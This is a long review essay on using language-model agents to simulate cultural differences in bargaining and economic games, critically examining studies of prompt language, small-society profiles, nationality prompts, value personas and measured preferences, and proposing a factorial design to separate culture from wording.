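Some of the difference between languages probably also comes from how skilled the models are in each one. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, extended the comparison to nine models, 30 languages and 14 dialogue games, including the three negotiation games. The median language other than English scored 10% lower than English and cost 31% more to run. Mistral Large 3 scored 54.6 in English and 12.3 in Maltese. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, performed much more evenly across languages, but GPT-5.4's scores still ranged from 93.9 in Italian to 74.1 in Romanian.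 An agent that loses track of the rules in Maltese might reject a good offer by mistake.

### Unequal deals

A low price hurts the person whose agent is selling a phone, whether it comes from culture, wording or a lack of skill. Eom and Khandwekar warn that users could get different deals or prices depending on the language of their interface. In their Gemini experiment, Korean would have helped buyers at the expense of sellers, even with the same phone, targets and model.

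More agreement isn't always better for the user. An agent that always closes the deal may sell too cheaply, while one that refuses to pay $81 because its target was $80 may lose a phone the buyer would happily have bought. Whether the English or the Korean agents served their users better depends on whether the target was a preference or a strict limit, which the prompts didn't specify.

Users would probably not notice if the language they used affected the deal they got. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a one-week marketplace in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't realise they were losing out. The difference there was in the model, not the language, but a Korean-speaking user would be in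 much the same position, because they would see only the negotiation in Korean and couldn't know how it would have gone in English.

Running costs could add to the inequality. If a company spends the same amount on every user's agent, users of the more expensive languages get less reasoning. Reasoning improved GPT-5's results by 25 to 37 points.

The evidence that prices differ by language is still limited. It comes mainly from one model in one pair of languages, and Sinha and colleagues found no significant price difference between English and the three Indian languages. A company could test its own agents by running the same listings in every language it offers. It would need to report results separately for buyers and sellers, and for each model, because the overall average can stay almost the same while GPT-4o's sellers lose several units in Gujarati.

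## Agents given profiles of small-scale societies

A cultural profile gives an agent information about a people that translating the prompt does not. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) kept the prompts in English and generated profiles of six small-scale societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. Agents with these profiles, which they call Synthetic Cultural Agents, then played the dictator and ultimatum games.

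All of these peoples except the Yanomami took part in the fifteen-society field experiments, so the agents can be compared with human results. No one seems to have run these games with the Yanomami, who live in the Amazon forests of Venezuela and Brazil. The paper concludes that the agents "qualitatively resemble" real people wherever data exist, but the counts in its appendix support this conclusion much less than the text suggests.

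### Building an agent

For the Hadza, a program searches Google for "What characterizes the Hadza tribe?" and downloads the text of the top results. It cuts the text into 2,000-word chunks, each overlapping the next by 200 words. It then turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these lists to find the ten chunks most relevant to the request for a profile.

Those chunks go into a prompt with instructions for a language model to write the profile using only the information provided, covering topics such as lifestyle, economic system, political ideologies, values and kinship. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, lets researchers see which pages a profile came from. The paper names both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as profile writers. Its code limits a profile to 500 tokens (pieces of words), so up to 20,000 words about a people become fewer than 400.

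GPT-3.5 then receives the profile as its system prompt, the instructions that come before the game, and must answer as a "representative member" of the tribe. It has $10 to divide, which the prompt describes as a day's work. For each split from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, the agent answers yes or no and gives its reasons. Each question is repeated 100 times, giving 1,100 answers for each people in each role.

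The researchers also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players and report comparable results, but they give no counts. Counts would help because models differ a lot in these games.

### Dictators who refused almost everything

A selfish dictator should agree to give nothing and refuse every other split. A fair-minded one should agree to give half. The agents did neither, and said yes to only 178 of 6,600 splits:

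| Agent | Agreed to give nothing (of 100) | Agreed to give half (of 100) | Agreed, all splits (of 1,100) | People in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane | 21 | 3 | 46 | average 32%, no gifts of zero |
| Machiguenga | 20 | 4 | 44 | no data |
| Orma | 11 | 4 | 35 | most often 50% |
| Hadza | 7 | 2 | 36 | average 20%, most often 10% |
| Aché | 3 | 0 | 13 | no data |
| Yanomami | 1 | 0 | 4 | no data |

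The differences between the agents are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001 in two tests. The chi-square statistic for agreement to give nothing is 38.3 with five degrees of freedom. A Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the agents at each split and combines the results, gives 27.5.

A dictator has to divide the money somehow, but if we group the answers into 600 sets of eleven, the agent accepts no split in at least 422 of them. The wording of the prompt may be the cause. An experimenter proposes that the agent give "at most" a certain amount, and the agent isn't told what happens if it refuses. It might refuse to give at most $3 because that is too much, because it is too little, or because it objects to the experimenter's interference.

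The agents also reverse the difference between the Tsimane and the Hadza. The Tsimane agent agreed to give nothing three times as often as the Hadza agent, a significant difference. In the field games that Henrich and colleagues report, no Tsimane dictator gave nothing, while gifts of zero were common among the Hadza. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe repeated the Hadza games in 2002 and reports in *Better to Receive Than to Give* that zero was then the most common gift.

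González Bonorino and colleagues instead emphasise that the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents were more willing to give nothing than the Aché agent. This fits anthropologists' accounts of family-level cooperation among the Machiguenga and Tsimane and meat-sharing among the Aché. The match may be a real success, but there are no dictator games with the Machiguenga or the Aché to check it against.

### Offers that barely differ

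In the ultimatum game, human proposers choose one offer. The agents instead approved or rejected each possible offer separately, so the paper has no average offer to compare with the field data. An agent that approves offers of 40%, 50% and 60% hasn't told us which it would make. The closest substitute is the average of all the offers an agent approved, which the appendix's counts allow us to work out:

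| | Average offer, people | Average approved offer, agent | Low offers refused, people | Low offers refused, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 51% | 55% | none | 158 of 200 |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | no low offers | 154 of 200 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | none | 149 of 200 |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 9 of 21 | 173 of 200 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 10 | 107 of 200 |
| Yanomami | no data | 46% | no data | 189 of 200 |

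(Low offers are those of 20% or less for people, and those of 10% and 20% for the agents. The Aché average comes from the 2001 account of the field study; the 2005 account gives 48%.)

People's average offers ranged from 26% to 51%, while the agents' averages, leaving aside the Yanomami, all fell between 55% and 58%. All five of these agents said yes most often to 60%, although the Tsimane agent said yes to 70% just as often. The agent without a profile also favoured 60%. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar loss of diversity when models answered moral questionnaires for different cultures. Larger models did not consistently do better, so a newer model might not solve the problem.

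Some of the mismatches between agents and people are extreme. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers of the five peoples, most often 15%, but the Machiguenga agent approved an offer of 60% in 75 of 100 trials, more often than any other agent. In Marlowe's 2002 games, the Hadza most often offered 10%, the offer that also earned proposers the most. The Hadza agent approved a 10% offer in 1 of 100 trials and a 60% offer in 65.

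The comparison for the Orma contains a mistake. González Bonorino and colleagues give the Orma's average offer as 31% and their most common offer as 30%, but the field study they cite gives 44% and 50%.

The agents differed much more in how often they approved offers. As proposers, the Machiguenga agent approved 330 of 1,100 offers, the Tsimane agent 181 and the Yanomami agent 73. The paper's test of proposers, which gives 60.8, compares the odds of approval at each offer. The result could therefore be highly significant even if all six agents preferred the same offer and some just approved offers more often.

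### Refusals

The Tsimane and Aché refused no offers in the first field study, but agents given their profiles refused roughly three-quarters of low offers. The agents also refused good offers. The Tsimane agent refused an equal split 41 times in 100, and refused 44 times in 100 when offered the whole $10.

González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the agents refused offers more often than people did. They suggest that the profiles may reflect the peoples' growing contact with markets, which would make the agents behave more like Westerners. But people in industrial societies refuse offers below 20% only about 40% to 60% of the time. Four of the five agents with field data refused offers of 10% and 20% more often than that, so market contact can't be the whole explanation.

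For the Hadza, some of the gap may come from the method. In 1998, each Hadza responder received one actual offer, and they refused 24% of offers. In 2002, Marlowe asked responders about the whole range of possible offers, and the share refused rose to 65%. He thinks the new method may explain the rise, because the Hadza seemed more willing to reject a possible offer than a real one. In that round, 77% of responders refused offers of 10% or less, which is not far from the agent's 87% at an offer of 10%. The method doesn't explain the gap for the Tsimane, who played in the same second round of field experiments, because the chapter about them is titled *The Tsimane' Rarely Punish* (Gurven).

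The best evidence that the agents qualitatively resemble the peoples in their profiles is that the Hadza refused low offers more often than the other four peoples, and the Hadza agent refused them more often than the other four agents. But even if the profiles had no connection with how people play, there would be a one in five chance that the Hadza agent refused most often.

According to the paper's text, the Hadza agent refused low offers significantly more often than both the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents. However, the paper's table shows a significant difference only from the Machiguenga agent (the adjusted p-value for the Tsimane is 0.31). The test is needlessly weak because it averages the counts for offers of 10%, 20% and 30%, and so treats 300 answers per agent as 100. Across all 300, the Hadza agent refused 230 times and the Tsimane agent 205, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors,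 so these two agents probably differ.

However, this only shows that GPT-3.5 responds differently to two pieces of text. An agent given a second Hadza profile, written from other web pages, might play as differently from the first Hadza agent as the Tsimane agent does. The paper doesn't report a test of this, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from differences between the peoples and how much from the particular profiles.

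### The agent without a profile

González Bonorino and colleagues use GPT-3.5 without a profile as their WEIRD benchmark. As a dictator, it gave something in all 100 trials, although giving nothing is typically the most common choice among university students. The researchers conclude that it is more generous than Western participants usually are, in line with earlier work on ChatGPT. As a responder, however, it rejected almost every offer of half or less, which is very odd for a generous player.

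The agent without a profile doesn't play like WEIRD people, so a profile that changes its behaviour doesn't necessarily move it away from Western norms. The prompt without a profile also differs in other ways, because it tells the model that it is an assistant and calls the other person a "player" instead of a "tribe member".

The researchers wanted to reproduce three findings from fieldwork: people are not purely selfish, societies differ, and economic and social life shapes how people play. Agents could reproduce the first by answering at random, and the second if GPT-3.5 reacted to any difference between the profiles, relevant or not. Only the third requires the agents' play to vary with economic and social life as people's does, and the evidence for that is mixed at best.

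The Yanomami agent shows how hard it is to interpret an agent when there are no human data. The paper describes it as closest to pure self-interest when it was dictator or proposer. But a selfish dictator would agree to give nothing, and this agent did so only once in 100 trials. A selfish responder would accept an offer of the whole $10, but this agent refused it 62 times. The researchers speculate that the Yanomami might reject the games because exchanges create obligations they don't want. That could be true of the Yanomami, but the agent's profile may simply have made GPT-3.5 answer "no".

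### Whose account of the Hadza?

The researchers acknowledge that the profiles are based mostly on writing by WEIRD outsiders. The pages their program found for the Hadza include Wikipedia, National Geographic, a radio network's article on gut bacteria, and a blog post that calls the Hadza lifestyle "depression-proof".

The Hadza agent seems to have learned from its profile that the Hadza value equality. In one sample answer it refused $6 and gave as its reason that it would get more than the proposer. It didn't apply this principle consistently, since it accepted the whole $10 in 83 of 100 trials. The prompt also puts the answer before the reasons, so the reasons can't have guided the choice. The researchers used the reasons partly as evidence that the agent understood the sums. They may be good evidence of that, but they are weak evidence that a cultural value produced the decision.

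Field researchers describe Hadza sharing less romantically. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* reports a game that 117 Hadza adults played in 2019. Each player started with more or fewer tokens than an anonymous campmate and could give or take tokens, each worth a banana chip. Among players who started with more, 41% gave some away and 30% took even more. The researchers concluded that demands from people who have less do more to maintain Hadza sharing than any preference for equality. A web page that accurately reports that the Hadza share their meat can still mislead an agent about what they do when nobody can ask them for it.

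A single profile also represents each whole society, and González Bonorino and colleagues say they don't model variation within a population. In Marlowe's 2002 ultimatum games with the Hadza, older people and heads of households offered more, and a model with age, marital status and household headship explained 45% of the variance in offers. The "representative" Hadza agent has no age or household, and asking it the same question 100 times doesn't add these characteristics.

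### Could the agents be recalling published results?

The field results have been public since 2001, and popular articles such as Science News' *A Fair Share of the Pie* describe how the Hadza played, so GPT-3.5's training data may well have included them. The agents also had the names of the peoples they represented, because their explanations mention the Hadza and Tsimane. The retrieved pages could also have contained game results, although none of the Hadza pages that the paper lists has a title about economic games. Exposure to the results, whether in training or through retrieval, is an inference.

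A late 2025 revision of *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations* accepts that the study fails a standard proposed by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, which requires that the results used to test a model be absent from its training text. The paper argues that "regurgitation" of such results would still be useful if it made the agents more representative. But a model can only recall results that already exist, which researchers can read themselves, and there are none for groups such as the Yanomami.

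González Bonorino told the marketing firm Pedowitz Group, in *Can AI Actually Represent Human Beings*, that after reviewers raised this worry, his team ran the model without their method and the results were completely off. This suggests that the profiles affect the answers, but it doesn't rule out recall, because an agent that isn't told to act as a Hadza person has no cue to recall Hadza results. A better check would be to give one agent only the society's name and another the profile with the name removed.

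The mismatches are some evidence that the agents were not recalling the published results in detail. An agent that reproduced the published tables would have accepted every offer as a Tsimane responder and made low offers as a Machiguenga proposer. A vaguer memory, such as that the Hadza often refuse low offers, could still explain the one ranking the agents got right.

### Piloting and prediction

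González Bonorino and colleagues present the agents as a complement to research with people, not a replacement for it. They suggest using the agents to try out instructions and generate hypotheses before an expensive field trip. The revision, which the American Economic Association included in the programme of its 2026 meeting, is more cautious than the original and calls the work a "proof-of-concept".

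One demonstration of piloting involves the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In one conversation, an Aché agent said it would prefer palm pith to guava, but after the experimenter gave it guava, it declined to swap it for palm pith. This looks like an endowment effect, but the agent gave gratitude and a belief in sharing as its reasons, and a polite chatbot might say the same about any gift.

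Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, support using the agents' predictions to decide which cultures are worth visiting. They expect researchers to fix the present flaws of simulated participants quickly, and they may be right about future agents. If Henrich had consulted the current ones before he visited the Machiguenga in 1996, however, he would have expected generous offers and frequent refusals, the reverse of what he found. Wrong predictions like this could do a lot of harm if researchers relied on them to choose which societies to study, though they do none if the researcher visits anyway.

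Using the agents to test instructions seems safer. If dictators in a pilot refuse nearly every possible split, that is a good reason to rewrite the question, whichever people the agents are supposed to represent.

The researchers propose to profile a people who have never played these games, record the agents' choices, and only then run the experiment in the field. The original paper calls this the ideal way to validate the method, and the revision still describes it as the next step. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The newer Hadza game allows a cheaper test, using a model whose training ended before those results came out. Researchers would have to fix the profile and the scoring rule in advance, however, because they already know the results and could otherwise adjust the profile until the agent reproduced them.

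## Agents given a nationality, value scores or measured preferences

González Bonorino and colleagues gave each agent a few hundred words about a whole people. Other researchers have given agents much less, such as the name of a country, or something more specific, such as one real person's choices in an earlier experiment. Most studies of nationality have used survey questions instead of games, while studies of individual preferences have used games but have hardly covered culture.

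### Naming a nationality

The crudest method is cultural prompting, telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Terryn, 2025) summarises an early test by Tao and colleagues (2024), who gave five GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey. They told each model either that it was an average human or that it was an average human born and living in a certain country. Without a country, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Naming a country reduced this bias in the newer models, but in some cases it didn't help or moved the answers further from that country's.

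Bulté and Terryn compared naming a nationality with translating the prompt. They put 63 survey questions about values to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They covered 11 countries and paired each with its main language. In one English prompt, they told the model to "Reply from the perspective of an American person" and then asked how important it is to have few desires, on a scale from 1 to 5. To test language alone, they asked the question in Turkish, for example, and told the model to reply from the perspective of "a human".

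Naming the nationality in the prompt brought the answers closer to real people's than translating the prompt did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. One explanation is that a Turkish prompt helps mainly by hinting that the person is Turkish, which is redundant once the nationality is named.

If anything, the comparison favoured translated prompts, because people in each country had answered the official local version of the survey, and the versions differ. The English version has a question about casual sex, while the Arabic one has a question about sex outside marriage. An English prompt about an Egyptian therefore contains a different question from the one Egyptians answered, yet the English prompts did just as well.

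Neither method removed the models' lean towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the size of the errors. The researchers told ten older models to answer a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede as "an average person from" each of 20 countries. The survey scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Averaged over the models, the 20 simulated countries had very similar scores near the middle of nearly every dimension, while the real countries were far apart.

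Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's real distance from the average country by the models' error for that country. Always guessing the average would give a ratio of 1, assuming the errors are averaged over the six dimensions, as the distances are. A ratio below 1 therefore means that guessing the average would have been more accurate than asking the models. This was true for 15 of the 20 countries, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. The United States had a ratio of 1.99 and Germany 1.13.

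The errors may be somewhat exaggerated because, as Bulté and Terryn point out, Hofstede's published scores include an unreported constant for each dimension, so absolute scores are not comparable. But a constant would shift every country's score by the same amount, so it can't explain why the simulated countries were so alike.

### Stereotypes and missing variation

Some of the answers in Bulté and Terryn's study were highly stereotyped. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Google's Gemini chose running bike tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Meta's Llama sometimes began its Russian answers with "Comrade". A survey counts only the numerical answer, but in a bargaining game this text would become part of the conversation and could affect how the other agent responds.

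Flattening, in which simulated members of a group are too much alike, is probably a bigger problem for simulations of exchange. Brazilian agents given only their nationality all have the same prompt, so they can differ only through randomness in the model's replies. When Bulté and Terryn repeated a question up to 12 times with different settings, an average of 87% of the replies matched the most common one. Most human variation in reciprocity and trust is within countries, so a country's name would leave most of it out, even if the model interpreted the name perfectly.

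Demographic descriptions can also exaggerate differences between groups, according to research that Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. This would be especially misleading combined with flattening. A simulation of two countries could then show a large gap between them and very little variation among the agents within each, which would make the gap highly significant in a statistical test.

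### Nationality in trust and public goods games

No study seems to have varied only the agents' nationality in a trust or public goods game, at least among the preprints where much of this work appears. In the closest experiments, Huynh and colleagues changed the language of a public goods game, and Ou and colleagues compared the trust-game behaviour of selfish and unselfish agents with that of people who had been less or more altruistic in a dictator game.

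Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, used personas that mention a place. One is a 35-year-old teacher who lives in Sydney, but her persona also includes a name, a family and a patient, nurturing character, any of which could affect how much she sends.

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted for nationality. Its agents have political identities and play dictator and trust games. It measures bias in the dictator game by how much more agents give to their own party's supporters than to the rival party's. People may likewise treat compatriots and foreigners differently, which an experiment would miss if it described only the agent's own nationality and not its partner's.

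### Drawing values around a national average

Researchers can make agents from one country differ by giving each its own value scores. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used each region's Hofstede scores as averages, assumed a standard deviation, and drew each agent's scores from around those averages. If a country scores 70 for individualism and the assumed standard deviation is 15, about two-thirds of its agents will score between 55 and 85, provided the scores follow a bell curve.

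The simulation covered Germany, mainland China and Hong Kong, with 200 agents for each. The agents read about a pointless administrative procedure, and the model estimated how strongly they would feel various emotions. Ni and colleagues compared the three strongest emotions with those from earlier laboratory experiments, in which software had identified emotions from people's faces. The score is the number of emotions in both lists divided by the number in either.

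People in mainland China mostly showed fear, surprise and anger, and Germans showed anger, frustration and confusion. Agents that gave the German answer for China would score 0.2, because the two lists share only anger out of five distinct emotions.

| | China, default | China, with culture | Germany, default | Germany, with culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
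| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(In Hong Kong, people's emotions showed no clear pattern, so there was no list to compare.)

Giving the agents cultural information hardly helped. The two OpenAI models matched the Germans almost perfectly without it, and adding it made Gemini much worse at representing people in China. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the Hofstede scores, because the agents with cultural information also had a job, a family background, a personality and past opinions on policies. The German and Chinese agents among them also read the scenario in their own language, while the default agents read it in English.

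A more basic weakness of the sampling method is that a national average contains no information about how much people differ. Ni and colleagues had to assume a standard deviation, so the spread of values among their agents reflects that assumption, not measurements of Germans or Chinese people. The average also doesn't show which values tend to occur together in the same person, so researchers who draw the six scores independently may create agents with combinations that are rare in real life.

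### Personas built from real survey answers

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) avoid these assumptions in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. To simulate Moldova, they sample Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and turn each person's answers to a few core questions into a persona made up of short descriptions of that person's values. If a respondent said that God is very important in their life, the persona might include a sentence to that effect. In one version of the prompt, they ask the model to answer "as a realistic adult living in" the country and to use the persona for the individual's views. Because each persona comes from one real person, it keeps that person's combination of values.

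The study tested 12 models on other questions from the same survey, in ten countries with very different values. In most combinations of model and country, agents with value personas predicted the country's average answers better than agents with only a nationality or a demographic description. The improvement was largest for countries that the models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding a nationality to an agent that already had a value persona made only a modest difference. For predicting survey answers, much of the useful information in a country's name seems to be about its people's values.

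The predictions still varied less than people's answers do. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes less likely answers more likely, but this also shifts the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction that restores the average. Here is an invented example with a four-point scale:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
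| Model's prediction | 1% | 82% | 16% | 1% | 2.17 |
| Higher temperature | 7% | 60% | 27% | 7% | 2.33 |
| With correction | 10% | 66% | 20% | 4% | 2.17 |

The first step raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 100%. Here T is 2, so this means taking square roots. The second step multiplies the probability of each answer r by e^(βr), with β chosen to bring the average back to 2.17, and rescales again. Abels and colleagues choose T by comparing the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers on the other survey questions.

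This works for a poll, where only the overall distribution matters. It is less suitable for a repeated game because it doesn't determine which agents should be generous. If added randomness makes an agent generous in one round and selfish in the next, its partners would find it hard to reciprocate.

Abels and colleagues tested only survey answers, and say it is still unknown whether the method works for behaviour. Some of their test questions were similar to those used to build the personas, which made the answers easier to predict. For example, someone who considers God very important will probably say the same about religion.

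### Preferences measured in games

Economists can measure people's generosity or trust with small paid tasks and then put each person's results in a different agent's prompt. The prompts then vary as the people in the sample do. An agent modelled on a generous person should also stay fairly generous from one round to the next.

In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) gave each of 1,000 agents one person's results from the Econographics dataset and had the agents play the ultimatum game with 100 coins. The dataset covers 1,000 people in the United States and includes 21 measures, such as altruism, trust, risk aversion and willingness to punish.

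Without these traits, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins. With them, agents refused low offers more often, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. For GPT-4o, the full set of traits reduced the distance between the agents' responses and people's by 69%. The distance for offers fell by only 18%, perhaps because a proposer also has to predict what the responder will accept.

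Different traits didn't always lead to different behaviour, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents offered 40 coins almost every time without traits, and when they were given a thousand descriptions of different people, their offers still clustered tightly, but around 50.

The study also has no control to separate the effect of the traits from the effect of varying the prompts. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so agents with identical prompts could hardly differ. Almost any text that varied between agents might have produced a spread of results closer to the human one. Giving agents scrambled traits would show how much of the improvement depends on the real ones. The researchers also acknowledge that the traits and the human results came from different groups of people.

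Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used preferences and play from the same experiment. Social value orientation measures how much people care about others' earnings compared with their own. Each person makes six choices between ways of dividing points, and the researchers convert the average amounts into an angle:

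angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50))

Someone who always takes the most for themselves, but gives the other person more when their own share stays the same, scores about 8°, while someone who always chooses the most equal split scores about 37°. Both scores were among the most common in the human sample.

The prompt lists the person's six choices, gives the resulting score and label, and includes the instruction "you must act accordingly during other tasks". The agents then play a centipede game. The first player can pass or end the game by taking 30 of the 40 points and leaving 10 for the other player. Each pass adds 40 points to the pot and gives the other player the same decision, for up to six turns. If both players pass every time, they get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

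More prosocial profiles generally made agents less likely to end the game, which matches the pattern in people. This is encouraging, since persona lines in the prisoner's dilemma experiments often had the opposite of the intended effect. Averaged over eight models, the profiles reduced the error in predicting people's choices by 25% in the version of the game that could end with nothing and by 36% in the version that could end with an equal split.

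But in the first version, an agent that flipped a coin at every turn matched people better than six of the eight models did, even when those models had their profiles. In the second version, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best, although it mostly failed a test of whether it understood the game. An agent can therefore match human play closely without following the reasoning that a person would need.

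### Choosing what to put in a profile

Na and colleagues asked which information about people is worth including. They had a language model read the records of real games, score each participant from 0 to 10 on features of their behaviour, and give evidence for each score. In one illustration, a player contributes 20, 20 and 18 tokens in a public goods game, then only 4 after two others give nothing. This player scores 8 for withdrawing after others behave badly.

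The researchers used some experiments to find the most useful features and then tested them on different people playing under different rules. They did this for public goods games, for bargaining among three people, and for a game in which players request an amount of money and get a bonus for a certain relation to the other's request. On their scale, 0 is the score of an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected between two human samples:

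| | Public goods | Bargaining | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One measured feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| All measured features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

One well-chosen feature did at least as well as the full profile. In the public goods games, that feature was the tendency to withdraw after others behave badly. Agents with demographic backstories from an American election survey scored −8.7 in these games, no better than agents without a profile. Nationality is also a demographic label, so this result is a reason to doubt that naming one would help much, although Na and colleagues didn't test it.

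A feature that worked in one game could lower scores in another. When agents in the public goods games received the best feature from the money-request games, their score fell to −68.0. A profile of how people in a country bargain might therefore be a poor guide to how they contribute to a common pot.

Matching the overall distribution also didn't guarantee that agents responded correctly to the rules. When Na and colleagues scored the money-request games separately for each set of payoffs, agents without profiles did better than those with them. Researchers who want to know how two societies would respond to a new rule need agents that respond correctly to rules.

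None of these three studies compared countries. Researchers could take the same measurements in several societies and give the results to agents, but they would have to do the fieldwork that simulations are supposed to replace. Someone who already has records of how people in Athens and Copenhagen play could still use such agents to explore rules that nobody has tried there.

### Stated beliefs that do not predict play

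A researcher without individual data might ask a model what it knows about a group and assume that the model's agents will act accordingly. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* They asked three models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Gemma 2) how characteristics such as age, education and personality affect trust. The same models then took the role of first player in a trust game, using 50 personas with these characteristics.

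Mannekote and colleagues compared the order a model predicted with the order in its play, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. The median correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how they asked. The predictions always matched for openness to experience, but for education the correlation was negative in all nine combinations of model and question. When they asked for predictions in dollars, the models also greatly overestimated how much such characteristics would matter.

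The characteristic closest to nationality was whether the persona was a US citizen. The predicted order matched in eight of the nine combinations, but with only two categories, a random guess would be right half the time.

Mannekote and colleagues also tried to change the agents' behaviour by adding beliefs about groups to the prompt. When they gave the Llama agents the model's own beliefs, the agents' play matched those beliefs more closely. When they slightly changed the order, the correlation between the stated beliefs and the agents' play was only 0.30 for the larger Llama model, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for the smaller Llama. These models are old, and the researchers suggest that models that reason at length may be more consistent.

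This is a particular problem for cultural framing, because researchers most need a prompt to work when a society differs from what the model would otherwise predict. Telling an agent that people somewhere refuse generous offers might have little effect if the model associates generosity with acceptance. Saponara and colleagues had more success with newer models by telling each agent about its own earlier choices. This may be partly because an agent can apply a fact about itself directly, but has to infer what one member of a group would do from a generalisation about the group.

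## Designing an exchange simulation that separates culture from wording

An agent that reads Greek instructions, talks in Greek and has a profile of Greek students differs from an ordinary English-language agent in three ways. If it forgives broken promises more easily, any of the three could be the reason, and so could a translation error. A researcher can only tell these explanations apart by varying each factor separately. The three-agent trading society of Wang and colleagues is convenient for this because its agents both read instructions and talk to each other.

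### Twenty-seven conditions

Suppose the researcher uses English, Danish and Greek, and writes profiles of students in Boston, Copenhagen and Athens, three of the cities where Herrmann and colleagues ran their public goods game. Combining every prompt language with every conversation language and every profile gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditions. Some of them are strange, such as Boston students who read Danish and bargain in Greek, but the design needs them. Here are invented results for five of the 27:

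| Prompt language | Conversation language | Profile | Fall in trade after a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Boston | 60% |
| Greek | Greek | Athens | 30% |
| Greek | English | Boston | 36% |
| English | Greek | Boston | 58% |
| English | English | Athens | 56% |

A study with only the first two rows would find that Athenian agents are much more forgiving. The other three rows change one factor at a time. The prompt language accounts for 24 of the 30 points, the conversation language for 2 and the profile for 4. The full design repeats each comparison in nine combinations of the other two factors, so it would also show whether, for example, the profile mattered only when the instructions were in English.

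With 20 runs per condition, the design needs 540 runs. At the original $35 a run, that costs $18,900.

Inference prices have fallen a lot since Wang and colleagues' paper came out in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the factor at about 13. Over 22 months, a fivefold annual fall would reduce the bill to about $990, and a thirteenfold one to about $170. These figures are rough, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for particular benchmarks and performance levels that range from about 3 to 1,000 times a year.

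The savings also depend on switching to a newer, cheaper model. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem less robust on other tasks, so a cheap model that matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test may not bargain like it. Running one condition on both a cheap and an expensive model would be a sensible check before paying for the other 26 conditions.

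### Translations and rewordings

Independent back-translation guards against changes in meaning. One person translates the English prompt into Greek, a second person who has never seen the original translates it back, and the researcher compares the two English versions. This would probably have caught the Arabic and Chinese prompts that listed penalties and then told agents to maximise a reward. It is worse at catching differences in tone, because a warm Greek sentence and a neutral one may come back as the same English. To check tone, the researcher could ask several bilingual readers to rate how friendly or stubborn each version sounds.

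Every agent, including the English-speaking ones, also needs the same kind of instruction about the conversation language. Otherwise the comparison has the same flaw as the Indian-language bargaining study, which gave an extra instruction only to the non-English agents.

Even a perfect translation is only one of many possible Greek prompts, so running it 20 times wouldn't show how agents respond to Greek in general. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how much a prompt's presentation can matter within one language. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same strategic persona, written in either a plain or a descriptive format. They cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one.

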